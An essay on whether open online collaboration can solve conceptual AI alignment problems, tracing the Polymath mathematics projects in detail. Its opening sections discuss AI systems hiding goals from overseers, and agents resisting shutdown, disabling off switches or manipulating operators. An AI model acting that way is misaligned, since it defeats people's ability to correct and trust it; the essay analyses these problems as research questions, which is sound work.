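# Can open online collaboration solve hard conceptual problems in AI alignment?

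## The question and the terms it needs

Open online collaboration is research done on the internet, where anyone may read the work in progress and contribute to it. Programmers built the Linux operating system this way, and volunteers wrote Wikipedia. Mathematicians took it up in 2009, when Timothy Gowers proposed attacking research problems through short comments on blogs. His proposal started the Polymath projects. In all of these efforts, the contributors knew roughly what the finished work would look like. Nobody knows that yet for some of the hardest problems in AI alignment, and it is an open question whether public discussion can help with them.

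AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals line by line. They train it on large amounts of text and then on graded examples of good behaviour, and watch how it behaves to find out what goals it has learned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the researcher who posts as evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Systems more capable than their overseers might pursue some other goal and hide it until nobody could stop them. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) therefore looks for a way to control an AI's motivations that works even when the AI could successfully go rogue. No settled method does this. Paul Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains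 a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

### What makes a problem conceptual

A problem is conceptual when its main difficulty lies in finding the right definitions, question or standard of success, rather than in carrying out a known method. For example, alignment researchers want to build an agent that accepts correction without resisting or manipulating the people who correct it. They call this property corrigibility, and it has proved hard to define.

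Suppose an agent with an off switch always takes the action with the highest expected score. Let V be the score it expects if it keeps running and S the score it gets if someone switches it off. If S is lower than V, the agent gains by disabling the switch or talking the operator out of using it. If S is higher, it gains by getting itself switched off, perhaps by frightening the operator. A designer can remove both incentives by making S always equal to V, but this only makes the agent indifferent to correction. That falls short of accepting correction, because the agent has no reason to keep the switch working or to report a loose wire.

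"Manipulating" is no easier to define. An agent that truthfully explains why switching it off would be a mistake seems to be informing its operator. An agent that picks which truths to mention, knowing how the operator will react, seems to be manipulating. But an agent that predicts people well knows how they will react to everything it says, so that knowledge can't be what separates manipulating from informing. A researcher could spend months on this without an experiment to run, because the property to test for is still undefined.

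By contrast, an experiment can settle whether fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure computer code also makes it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. A researcher can train one copy on insecure code and another on sound code, ask both the same questions and count the bad answers. In an experiment published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code made models notably misaligned. Carlsmith cites the experiment as an example of empirical alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Other teams could repeat and vary the test straight away. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a survey of alignment research in 2025, lists 17 papers on the effect and includes shutdown resistance among the behaviours that such training can cause.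 Laboratories can count how often a given model resists shutdown, but that count doesn't settle what an ideal agent would do about the loose wire.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research slightly differently, by how people judge the work. In what he calls normal science, they can rely on experiments or proofs. In conceptual research, which for him includes philosophy, futurism and parts of alignment, they can only think and argue, and he considers humanity's record at that fairly weak. Einstein's relativity introduced new concepts, but it was not conceptual research by his test, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Corrigibility is conceptual under both definitions. Relativity is still the more encouraging case for open collaboration, because it makes sense to ask a crowd for ideas that are hard to find but easy to check.

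### Is alignment preparadigmatic?

Many alignment researchers explain their lack of settled methods by calling the field preparadigmatic, a term that draws on the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn traced mature sciences back to achievements such as Newton's *Principia* or Lavoisier's chemistry, which he called paradigms. Each was striking enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Students who learn a field from the same worked examples seldom disagree about its fundamentals, so they can get on with detailed work. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, summarizes Kuhn's account in four phases: a pre-science without a unified framework, normal science under a paradigm, a crisis as anomalies pile up, and a revolution that installs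 a new paradigm. To call alignment preparadigmatic is to say that it is in the first phase, with no exemplary result that everyone builds on and no common test of a good answer.

Recent papers give the label considerable support, whether or not they use Kuhn's word. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers share a high-level idea of value alignment but define it in diverse and often shallow ways, if they define it at all. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls for shared terminology across the field's sub-communities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) finds the rules of evidence unsettled too: mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, while alignment research needs different standards because it must account for the worst case. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay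 and Riedel (2026) call "AI alignment" a "broad and often contested label". One reader replied that most of the key questions are philosophical and lie in areas that "lack foundational concepts and data".

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that share the name "alignment". Under Task Reliability, an aligned system does what its developers and users want. Under Social Judiciousness, it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Under Takeover Avoidance, it does not optimise for undesirable outcomes in the real world, in particular by seizing control. Suppose a laboratory makes its model hallucinate less (invent fewer falsehoods). This is progress under Task Reliability, and someone worried about misinformation will welcome it too. A researcher who fears takeover may object, because the same change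 makes the system more competent, and perhaps better at scheming against its overseers. The three groups can therefore disagree about whether the work was good even if they agree on every measurement.

By contrast, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) aims to describe a "dominant paradigm" of value in AI research. It starts from four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, the first of which is Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences. All four came from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The sequence looks much like the pattern Kuhn described, in which a striking result is followed by others that extend it.

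Carlsmith likewise thinks that a lot of alignment research is already normal science. There is no census of how much of it happens inside AI companies, but his examples give a rough idea. Of the seven empirical studies he lists, six had authors at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and five date from 2025. Only one of his eleven examples of conceptual work dates from that year. He picked both lists by hand, so they show a tendency at most. He also expects that building a safe superintelligence will take more conceptual work. He reports that some people in the field consider such work the only kind that matters, while others consider it irrelevant.

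A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected to his division, arguing that normal science depends on conceptual progress more than Carlsmith allows. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after their release and found very different numbers. Somebody has to work out what each number measures before any of them is useful. Other researchers distrust the Kuhnian frame altogether. They point out that Kuhn's evidence was a set of historical case studies, and that large engineering efforts such as the Apollo programme may be a better model for building safe AI than the birth of a science.

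Much of this dispute can be resolved by considering different parts of the field separately. *My research agenda and work* sorts most alignment research into empirical study of current systems and theory about idealised agents. Researchers have exemplary results and standard methods for training an assistant to follow instructions, but not for corrigibility in a system smarter than its operators, so "preparadigmatic" is still a fair description of problems like corrigibility.

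### Nielsen's condition

Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing pioneer who became an advocate of open science, asked in *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) when a crowd on the internet can outperform experts. One of his examples is the 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov and an online "world team", which had about 50,000 people from 75 countries, according to Physics Today's review of the book. Kasparov needed 62 moves to win and called it the greatest game in the history of chess. Nielsen argues that many of the players were as good as Kasparov in some small area of the game, and that the discussion let the right person contribute at the right moment. *A networker's manifesto for open research* (Gilding, 2012) lists the methods that make this possible: organisers split the problem into small tasks that people can work on more or less independently, welcome small contributions, and keep earlier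 work where everyone can reuse it.

Nielsen argues that these devices work only where participants have a shared praxis, a body of knowledge and technique that lets them agree on which contributions are good. When a chess player suggests a bad move, someone else can show the reply that refutes it, which usually settles the matter. In Nielsen's view, the fine arts, politics and most of economics have no shared praxis. People in those fields cannot agree on what the problem is, so a tool that brings more of them together does not help. Groups without a shared praxis tend to fall back on what everyone already knows and on the opinions of their high-status members.

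Nielsen argued from examples while campaigning for open science. Gilding noticed that Nielsen's argument is awkward for the second half of the book, which calls for new scientific institutions, because the study of institutions has no shared praxis. Some of Nielsen's cases also show that shared praxis is not enough. Attempts to set up wikis in quantum computing, genetics, string theory and chemistry failed even though the scientists shared plenty of technique, because scientists' careers depend on published papers and wiki entries don't count towards them.

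The argument predicts trouble for a preparadigmatic field. If fifty people posted proposals for corrigibility in a public thread, one reader might reject a proposal because the agent would keep quiet about the loose wire. Another might think that reporting faults was never part of the definition. A third might think the exercise is pointless because language models are not agents maximising a score. None of them could demonstrate that another had made an error. As the thread grew, no approach would ever be ruled out, and a newcomer could not tell which one to work on. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms intellectual progress social*, a discussion about how alignment research is organised, similarly said that researchers who want to work in the same direction need to agree a good deal on "this is progress" and "this is not progress".

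But Nielsen's condition is about collaboration at scale. A few people who have argued long enough to share standards might still make progress in public while others watch. Discussion might also produce shared standards over time.

Much conceptual alignment work has appeared on two linked sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a public forum, in 2009. Its team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018, hoping that open online collaboration could solve hard conceptual problems in AI alignment. Everyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post on it. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where any registered user may comment. The team thought that in an earlier decade it might have started a journal or a conference. It chose a forum because it expected faster and fuller peer review there, and it hoped the exchange would help the field form good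 standards and methods.

By 2026 other people had started such a journal after all, the Alignment Journal. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026) acknowledges that online publication is very fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but describes the feedback as "extremely uneven and illegible", with little expert review except for the most popular work. The journal rejects benchmark papers without review and asks for claims that would still hold if any particular model or dataset were deleted. It will accept, among other things, "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong".

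### Three kinds of progress, four features

Progress on a conceptual problem can mean stating the problem precisely, solving a problem somebody has already stated, or getting other people to build on the result. Work can make one kind of progress without the others. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not had time to prove. They wrote down a formal criterion for doing this well and gave an algorithm that meets it. Few in the field deny that they stated a real problem and solved it, but some alignment researchers think the solution has not given others much to work with. A paradigm in Kuhn's sense requires people to build on earlier results, though some writers on LessWrong emphasize the first kind of progress and hold that well-stated open problems are what set a paradigm up.

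Four features of a collaboration may affect how far it gets. One is how precisely the problem is stated at the start. Contributors who are given a worry rather than a conjecture must agree on what the worry is before they can work on it. Another is decomposition, which means splitting a problem into parts that different people can work on separately. A crowd has little advantage over one person if everybody needs to keep the whole problem in mind, and a problem is hard to split before anyone knows what a solution would look like.

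Verification means deciding whether a contribution is correct, or whether it is progress at all. People can do this individually or by vote, or a computer can do it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. On the worst fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so adding judges does not help. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers might discover such a mistake only when a dangerous system is released.

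Who does the work also matters, including their expertise and whether they are paid. If a site is open to thousands but three specialists write everything of value on it, its openness explains little of the result. Experts who review alignment research on a forum generally get no reward for their time, whereas the Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews.

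## How Polymath1 proved a theorem in blog comments

Polymath1, the first of Gowers's projects, began in February 2009 and produced a new proof of a difficult theorem. Its contributors had a shared praxis in Nielsen's sense, so it shows how open collaboration works when people already agree on what to prove and what counts as a proof. The record is unusually complete because most of the work took place in numbered comments on public blogs.

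### The theorem

The density Hales-Jewett theorem is about strings of symbols. The set [k]^n contains all strings of length n whose symbols are whole numbers from 1 to k. With k = 3 and n = 2, there are nine such strings, from 11 to 33, which can be arranged in a 3-by-3 grid. *The Density Hales-Jewett Theorem and Open-Source Mathematics*, a seminar abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study, defines a combinatorial line using a template with at least one wildcard. For k = 3, replacing every wildcard with 1, then 2, then 3 gives the three strings in the line. The template 1\* gives 11, 12, 13, and \*\* gives 11, 22, 33 because the two wildcards always change together.

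The 3-by-3 board has seven lines: three rows, three columns and one diagonal. The other diagonal (13, 22, 31) would win a game of noughts and crosses, but no template produces it, since its first symbol rises while its second falls. Removing 11, 23 and 32 leaves six points (12, 13, 21, 22, 31, 33) that contain no line. Removing 11 breaks the first row, the first column and the diagonal, 23 breaks the second row and the third column, and 32 breaks the third row and the second column. Six is the maximum, because each of the three rows has to lose at least one point.

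So a set can hold two thirds of the board and still avoid every line. The largest possible share falls slowly as the strings get longer. With n = 6, a set can hold 450 of the 729 strings, about 62 per cent, and still avoid every line. The theorem guarantees that this share eventually falls below any positive level. Even a set with only one string in a hundred, however carefully chosen, must contain a line once the strings are long enough. Austin (2009), in *Deducing the Density Hales-Jewett Theorem from an infinitary removal lemma*, gives the exact statement: for every k and every density δ > 0, if n is large enough, any subset of [k]^n that contains at least a fraction δ of the strings contains a combinatorial line.

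Mathematicians already knew that this was true. Hales and Jewett proved a weaker version in 1963, about colouring the strings, and Furstenberg and Katznelson proved the density version in 1991. *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) calls the density version one of the deepest results in its area. It easily implies Szemerédi's theorem, that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. But Furstenberg and Katznelson's proof used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems, and gave no estimate of how large n has to be. Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof, one that works directly with finite sets of strings.

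His stated aim was even narrower: the group would either make his proposed approach to the case k = 3 work or explain why it couldn't. He put the chance of achieving even that at "substantially less than 100%".

### Gowers's rules

In January 2009 Nielsen posted a talk on his blog arguing that the internet would allow much larger scientific collaborations. A day later, on 27 January, Gowers offered to test the idea, according to the sociologist Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*. Large collaborations usually work on problems that split naturally into subtasks, such as searching for a new largest prime on thousands of idle computers. In a passage excerpted by Nielsen, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers asked about problems that do not split naturally into a vast number of subtasks.

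He had three reasons to think a crowd might help even there. Finding the right idea takes some luck, and a larger group has more chances to get lucky. Different people also know different things. Finally, some people like to propose ideas, while others prefer to criticise them, work out the details or restate confused ideas more clearly. In a big enough group, everyone could do what they were best at.

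Gowers posted twelve ground rules and soon expanded them to fifteen. According to *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, comments were supposed to be short and express a single idea, and undeveloped ideas were particularly welcome. Contributors were supposed to put off technical work until they clearly needed it and avoid comments that required thinking with paper at hand. Gowers explained that "the whole point is that we should all display our thought processes". Ideally, the group would solve the problem without anyone having to think all that hard.

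The rules address a common source of waste in research. A mathematician working alone can spend a week on an approach that a colleague could refute in two minutes, and may never mention a half-formed idea that the colleague could have finished. Posting early makes both kinds of help possible, but it takes some nerve because it means being wrong in front of other mathematicians. Participants did still calculate in private, and Barany describes the ban on doing so as more of a guiding principle than a practice.

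Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a Fields Medalist like Gowers, joined the discussion at once. In an early comment, he suggested that suitable problems would break into sub-problems that people can work on in parallel. This was close to the kind of problem Gowers had set aside. The participants did not expect the work to be highly parallelizable, but they ended up needing some parallel work as well as some that could not be divided.

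### From the first comments to a proof

Gowers opened the mathematical discussion on 1 February with a post containing 38 brief ideas, according to a student project, *an analysis of polymath 1*. The Mathematical Association of America (2009) reported that the first replies came from Jozsef Solymosi of the University of British Columbia; Jason Dyer, a high school mathematics teacher in Arizona; and Tao. Comments were arriving in large numbers within 24 hours, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on a later project. Nielsen counted nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments in the first week in *update on the polymath project*.

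Tao first wanted to put everything in one large thread and sort it out later. The thread soon became too long to follow, and after some debate and a poll Gowers divided the work. People looked for a proof of the general theorem on Gowers's blog and worked out exact numbers for short strings, such as the six points in the 3-by-3 case, on Tao's. Each new thread's numbering started at a new multiple of 100, so no two numbered comments shared a number. Nielsen set up a wiki for definitions, background and partial results. Roughly every hundred comments, Gowers or Tao wrote a summary, turning the loose ideas into mathematical statements.

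Several participants in turn worked on the idea of ignoring the order of the symbols in a string and counting only its 1s, 2s and 3s. A template with a 1s, b 2s, c 3s and r wildcards gives three strings, with counts (a+r, b, c), (a, b+r, c) and (a, b, c+r). On a triangular grid of the possible counts, these three points form an equilateral triangle with side r. So if a set of grid points contains no such triangle, the strings with those counts contain no line.

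In the 3-by-3 example, the grid has six points. Removing the string 11 deletes the point (2, 0, 0), and removing 23 and 32 deletes (0, 1, 1), because both strings have one 2 and one 3. The remaining four points contain no upright triangle.

Solymosi had begun the discussion by proposing an easier, related problem about "corners". A corner is a point in a square grid together with the points an equal distance to its right and above it. Corners correspond to the same triangles, because dropping the number of 3s from the three counts leaves (a+r, b), (a, b+r) and (a, b). Dyer, who could not follow all the advanced arguments, worked on Fujimura's problem, a puzzle about how many coins can stay on a triangular grid without forming a triangle. Gil Kalai and Gowers conjectured that, if strings are weighted suitably, no line-free set outweighs the ones that come from the coin puzzle. This "hyper-optimistic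 conjecture", as the group called it, would have proved the case k = 3. Others worked out bounds for larger grids and collected them on the Polymath wiki.

Aron (2011) reports in *How to build the global mathematics brain* that the puzzle did not relate to the theorem in the way Dyer and others had suspected, but that Dyer's exploration still contributed significantly to the final proof. The group took the plan of that proof from Miklós Ajtai and Endre Szemerédi's 1970s proof that every dense set of grid points contains a corner.

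The plan is called a density increment. Suppose a set with density δ contains no line. The first step is to find a smaller copy of the cube inside the original, such as all the strings of the form 1xyx as x and y run from 1 to 3, in which the set's density is higher than δ by at least a fixed amount. Any line in the smaller copy is also a line in the original, so the set has no line in the copy, and the argument can be repeated there. If n is large enough to leave room for all the rounds, the density eventually passes 100 per cent, which is impossible, so the set must contain a line.

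The hard part is to show that a line-free set bunches up in this way. The wiki listed a first outline of such an argument, marked "ultimately didn't work", and a second that seemed fine but needed more checking. On 24 February Gowers wrote "Got it!" and promised the details in an hour, after his lecture. He added that they would be comment 812 if nobody else commented first.

On 10 March, 37 days after the opening post, he published an entry titled "Problem solved (probably)". The group had set out to prove the theorem for k = 3 but had proved it for every k, using a different method from the one he had proposed. No one needed to argue about whether this was an improvement, because a proof for every k includes a proof for k = 3.

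Gowers had suggested a collective pseudonym in his first post, and the papers appeared under the name D.H.J. Polymath, after the initials of the theorem. Tao credited Ryan O'Donnell with most of the writing on the main paper, published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2012. It contained the first combinatorial proof of the theorem and the first bound on how large n has to be. A second paper collected the results on short strings. Other mathematicians soon built on the work. *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) follows the Polymath argument but simplifies it significantly.

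### Who did the work

Published counts of contributors range from 14 to 133 because they use different criteria and cover different periods. Nielsen made a rough count after the first week. On 20 March, in *The Polymath project* (2009), he counted the people whom the project's timeline credited with notable mathematical contributions. Prospect's *go figure* covers the five weeks up to the announcement. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, made the first detailed analysis of the comments, and Aron reports their totals. Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, gathered every post up to July 2009 that they could find through the wiki's links.

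| Source | What it covers | People | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | Substantive mathematics, first week | about 14 | nearly 300 |
| Nielsen | People: notable mathematics on the timeline. Comments: all mathematical ones, to 20 March | 23 | over 1,000 |
| Prospect | First five weeks | almost 30 | some 800 |
| Cranshaw and Kittur | Contributors and the network of their comments | 39 | 1,228 |
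| Gargiulo and colleagues | All users and posts, 1 February to 4 July | 118 | 1,867 |
| *an analysis of polymath 1* | Gowers's blog, 112 days | 133 | 1,270 |

The larger figures include people who commented only once, perhaps to ask about procedure. The student project counted more people than Gargiulo and colleagues did, even though it covered fewer comments, and it does not explain why. A fair estimate is that between 20 and 40 people did a noticeable amount of mathematics.

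Gargiulo and colleagues found that the most active 10 per cent of users within that group, about a dozen people, wrote about 80 per cent of the posts. Gowers and Tao wrote the most. But Cranshaw and Kittur found that almost everyone contributed something influential, and that some people who commented only a few times had a large effect on the proof. To measure influence, they traced which comments referred to which and took the milestones from the project's timeline. A comment ranked highly if it was a milestone or led to one, set off many replies, or usefully linked other contributions. Seniority, which they estimated from citation counts, did not predict how much people wrote or how important their comments were.

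These measures are closer to a comment's influence on the conversation than to its mathematical necessity, since a tempting mistake can attract thirty replies. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020) reviewed this research in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* and wanted more justification for the way Cranshaw and Kittur measured concepts such as leadership. Varshney (2012) used the same map of comments in *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* and found that the largest group connected by references had 299 comments, about a quarter of the total, and that many of the separate fragments were comments that led to nothing. This probably overstates how much of the discussion was wasted, because a comment can help a reader who never cites it.

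Gargiulo and colleagues used another measure, calling a post innovative if its mathematical vocabulary differed from what came just before it but resembled what came after. By this measure, the most active users in Polymath1 produced more than their share of innovation, even allowing for how much they wrote, while in one later project occasional contributors produced the most. The researchers also found that on days when more people took part, each person posted more. In Polymath1, twice as many participants went with about two and a half times as many posts. They suggest that occasional visitors stimulated the regulars, but an exciting development that drew in both groups would produce the same pattern.

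Besides doing mathematics, Gowers and Tao decided when to open new threads, and Barany thinks their running assessments determined which ideas the other participants took up. Cranshaw suggests that their fame also drew people in, since graduate students rarely get to work with two Fields medallists. Tao thought that anyone willing to put time and energy into keeping the discussion coherent could organise such a project, even if they weren't a leading mathematician, but Gowers later told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that these projects tend to need an organiser with a high profile. Polymath1 doesn't show which of them is right, because its organisers had both the fame and the energy.

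The division of labour between the two blogs worked well, since someone could search for large line-free sets of short strings without following the general proof, and vice versa. Attempts to run parallel discussions within either half mostly failed, according to Pease and colleagues' summary of the Cranshaw and Kittur study. The exception was a reading group that Tao set up for the background material. Tao's remark about parallel sub-problems was therefore right about the split between the blogs, but the search for the general proof stayed close to a single conversation.

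That made it hard to join late. Most of the core contributors were there from the start. By the third week a newcomer had to read hundreds of technical comments in chronological order, while more than twenty new ones arrived each day. One participant complained that it was "awfully tough to keep up with a certain pair of powerhouses". Contributors also had to hear about the project in time, which favoured people who already read mathematical blogs. They then had to enter their formulas in blogging software that turned one mathematician's 48 into an emoticon.

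### The six-expert objection

Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) reported the objection that six professional mathematicians had done most of the work. If so, Polymath1 was an ordinary collaboration held in public, and is little evidence of what a crowd can do.

Gowers had conceded a good part of this a year earlier. He wrote that he had expected dozens of contributors, but the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". He could presumably have emailed them instead. Even so, a handful of people is a large team for mathematics, and he was struck by how fast this one moved. A few days in, he wrote that "this process is to normal research as driving is to pushing a car". He also told Aron that other people's comments acted as a random stimulus, sending his mind in fruitful directions it might not have taken otherwise. That could have happened on a private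 mailing list too. Nobody has given the same problem to the same six people in private, so there is no way to measure what openness added to their speed.

There is better evidence that openness helped people outside the core group. Tim Austin posted his own new proof of the theorem on 9 March, a day before Gowers's announcement, and cited Polymath1 as crucial to it. He could do so because the unfinished work was already public. Austin was at Tao's university and might have heard about the ideas anyway, but the blogs made them available to everyone else at the same time, including Dyer, who would probably not have been on anyone's mailing list.

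Nielsen had likewise acknowledged in March 2009 that Polymath1 fell well short of mass collaborations such as Linux and Wikipedia. But he pointed out that it had lasted only seven weeks, while Linux had taken years to build its community. Six months after Linus Torvalds announced Linux, its mailing list had 196 people, most of whom were only watching. Nielsen thought more people than that had followed Polymath1. He also thought the project may have stayed small partly because it succeeded so quickly.

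Still, he doubted that it could have grown much larger in its existing form. Nielsen argues that each new participant adds to what all the others have to read, until people spend their effort following the conversation instead of working on the problem. Gowers had a simpler explanation. He had hoped that many people could make small contributions, but had not properly thought through that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture".

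Gowers wondered whether this was true of mathematics in general or only of the way he had run the project. Programmers contribute to Linux without understanding all of it. Nielsen pointed out that a programmer needs to read only the current code, and often only a small part of it, whereas a Polymath contributor also needed to read much of the earlier discussion. Open-source projects also keep public lists of bugs, where a beginner can look for one small enough to fix, and Nielsen thought mathematicians might keep a similar list of small problems. The Polymath wiki did list jobs for casual participants in 2009. The jobs included expanding the bibliography, pointing out unclear passages, speeding up a computer search and suggesting a logo.

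## The later Polymath projects and where they stalled

Fifteen more numbered projects followed Polymath1 in the ten years after its launch. Some succeeded, and several ran out of ideas or participants. In a few cases, somebody else solved the problem years later. The table covers the main projects, and most of its dates come from the wiki Nielsen set up.

| Project | Problem | Dates | What the project achieved | Who finished it or got further |
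|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Find large primes quickly without relying on chance | 2009–10 | A partial result about counting primes | Three participants published the partial result in 2012 |
| 5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 2010, 2012 | A reduction to a more tractable problem | Terence Tao solved it in 2015 |
| 7 | Hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | 2012–13 | Partial arguments and a numerical plan | Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal proved it in 2020 |
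| 8 | Reduce the gap in Zhang's theorem on primes | 2013–14 | From 70 million to 4,680, then to 246 | The project, using James Maynard's new method |
| 10 | Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture | From 2015 | No proof | Alweiss, Lovett, Wu and Zhang greatly improved the known bound in 2019 |
| 11 | Frankl's union-closed sets conjecture | 2016–17 | No proof | Justin Gilmer proved a weaker version in 2022 |
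| 12 | Rota's basis conjecture | 2017 | No proof | Bucić, Kwan, Pokrovskiy and Sudakov got halfway in 2018 |
| 13 | If die A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, does A tend to beat C? | 2017 | Settled a main conjecture | The project |
| 14 | Which groups have a certain notion of length? | 16–21 December 2017 | Solved | The project |
| 15 | Bound the de Bruijn–Newman constant | From 2018 | Upper bound cut from 0.5 to 0.22 | David Platt and Tim Trudgian lowered the bound to 0.2; a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 fixed the value at 0 |
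| 16 | Simplify the proof that the plane needs at least five colours if points one unit apart must differ | From 2018 | A much smaller example | The project |

The constant in Polymath15 is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Brad Rodgers and Tao had just proved that the constant cannot be negative, so the project worked on the upper bound. Nobody involved thought the project could realistically prove the hypothesis. An AI-assisted proof in November 2026 showed that the constant is exactly zero.

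Projects 8, 15 and 16 each aimed to reduce a number, and all three reduced it substantially. Projects 13 and 14 answered questions that few people had worked on before. The five that set out to prove a well-known conjecture outright (5, 7, 10, 11 and 12) all ended without a proof. Individual experts had also failed to prove those conjectures for decades, so the results don't show that a group does worse on them than one person would, only that the format didn't provide a quick way to prove them.

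### How Polymath8 narrowed the gap between primes

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. The twin prime conjecture is that this bound can be lowered to 2, but nobody before Zhang had proved any finite bound without assuming an unproved conjecture. He did not try to find the smallest bound his method allowed.

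Zhang's proof uses patterns of whole numbers. A pattern is admissible if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one remainder on division by p. The pattern (0, 2, 6) is admissible, but (0, 2, 4) is not, because its members leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3. Wherever that pattern sits on the number line, one member lands on a multiple of 3. Zhang proved that any admissible pattern with 3,500,000 members has infinitely many positions where at least two members land on primes. Those two primes are no further apart than the pattern's largest and smallest members.

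Mathematicians could therefore lower the bound either by finding a narrower pattern with the same number of members, k, or by proving the theorem for a smaller k. If it held for k = 3, the pattern (0, 2, 6) would give a gap of at most 6.

| Bound on the gap | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang | New estimates of how evenly primes are spread |
| 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko | Replaced one crude bound |
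| 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison | Found a narrower pattern by computer |
| 4,802,222 | Blog commenters, by 4 June 2013 | Tightened Zhang's argument, reducing k to 341,640 |
| About 390,000 | Polymath8 | Chose the best function for one step, reducing k to 34,429 |
| About 280,000 | János Pintz, with corrections by the project | Optimised the constants |
| 4,680 | Polymath8, with ideas from several specialists | Improved every stage, reducing k to 632 |
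| 600 | Maynard | Found a new and simpler method |
| 246 | Polymath8 with Maynard | Extended his method and computations |

Polymath8 began almost by accident. Lewko made his improvement in an offhand remark on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Morrison then wrote a blog post about his own, and readers added further small improvements in the comments. Tao had planned to return to other research, but he recalls in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* that ten minutes' work offered a chance of briefly holding the world record. The group soon made Morrison's post, retroactively, the first post of the project.

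By the second week of June, the project had five loosely connected teams, which Tao compares to a factory production line. Two of them improved different estimates in Zhang's proof. A third combined the estimates into a statement about how primes are distributed, a fourth turned that statement into a value of k, and the last looked for the narrowest pattern with k members. An advance by any team could produce a new record within a day. Later, a few lines of code did most of the conversion from advance to record. The resulting paper was 163 pages long, but no participant had to understand all of it during the research.

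Polymath1 mostly lacked this decomposition. Andrew Sutherland, a computational number theorist at MIT, joined because finding narrow patterns was a self-contained problem close to his expertise, which he could work on without first understanding Zhang's estimates. Sutherland also credits the project's success to the fame of the problem, a number that measured progress, and a leader who understood the whole project. He considers these features sufficient in this case, though perhaps not necessary in general.

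Some of the progress to 4,680 came from new arguments rather than tuning. When k fell to about 6,000, an error term that everyone had safely ignored became large enough to block further progress. Pintz, who had been following from outside, found a better way to cut off the calculation and shared it with the group. Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson, who had been studying a closely related problem, contributed a simpler and stronger treatment of one of Zhang's three main estimates. Michel thinks they would probably never have published such a technical improvement without the project.

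Maynard was not part of this first phase. He had been working on related problems as a graduate student and had read some of the posts, but he meant to avoid competing with the project. He returned to an idea he had abandoned several months earlier and saw how to make it work. His method brought the bound down to 600 without the new estimates that had been the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently.

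The group had cut the bound by a factor of about 15,000, and Maynard then cut it by another factor of about eight. The size of these reductions is a poor guide to the value of the ideas, since the first improvements came from reading just two pages of Zhang's paper. The participants had been improving the steps of Zhang's proof, while Maynard found a way to do without much of it.

Maynard then joined them for the second phase. Faster code and more powerful computers brought the bound from 600 down to 300, and further work brought it to 246. Maynard had also obtained a gap of 12 by assuming a standard conjecture about primes. To improve on that, the participants needed a certain measure of efficiency to exceed 2. Over several frustrating weeks they raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then 1.951. They then found that they could allow a slightly wider class of functions with a small loss elsewhere,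 which raised the efficiency to 2.018. Under a stronger conjecture, this gave a gap of 8 and eventually 6, the lowest that any method of this type can reach. Collective work did produce a new idea here, but the participants always knew exactly how far they were from success.

### What Polymath5 left for Tao

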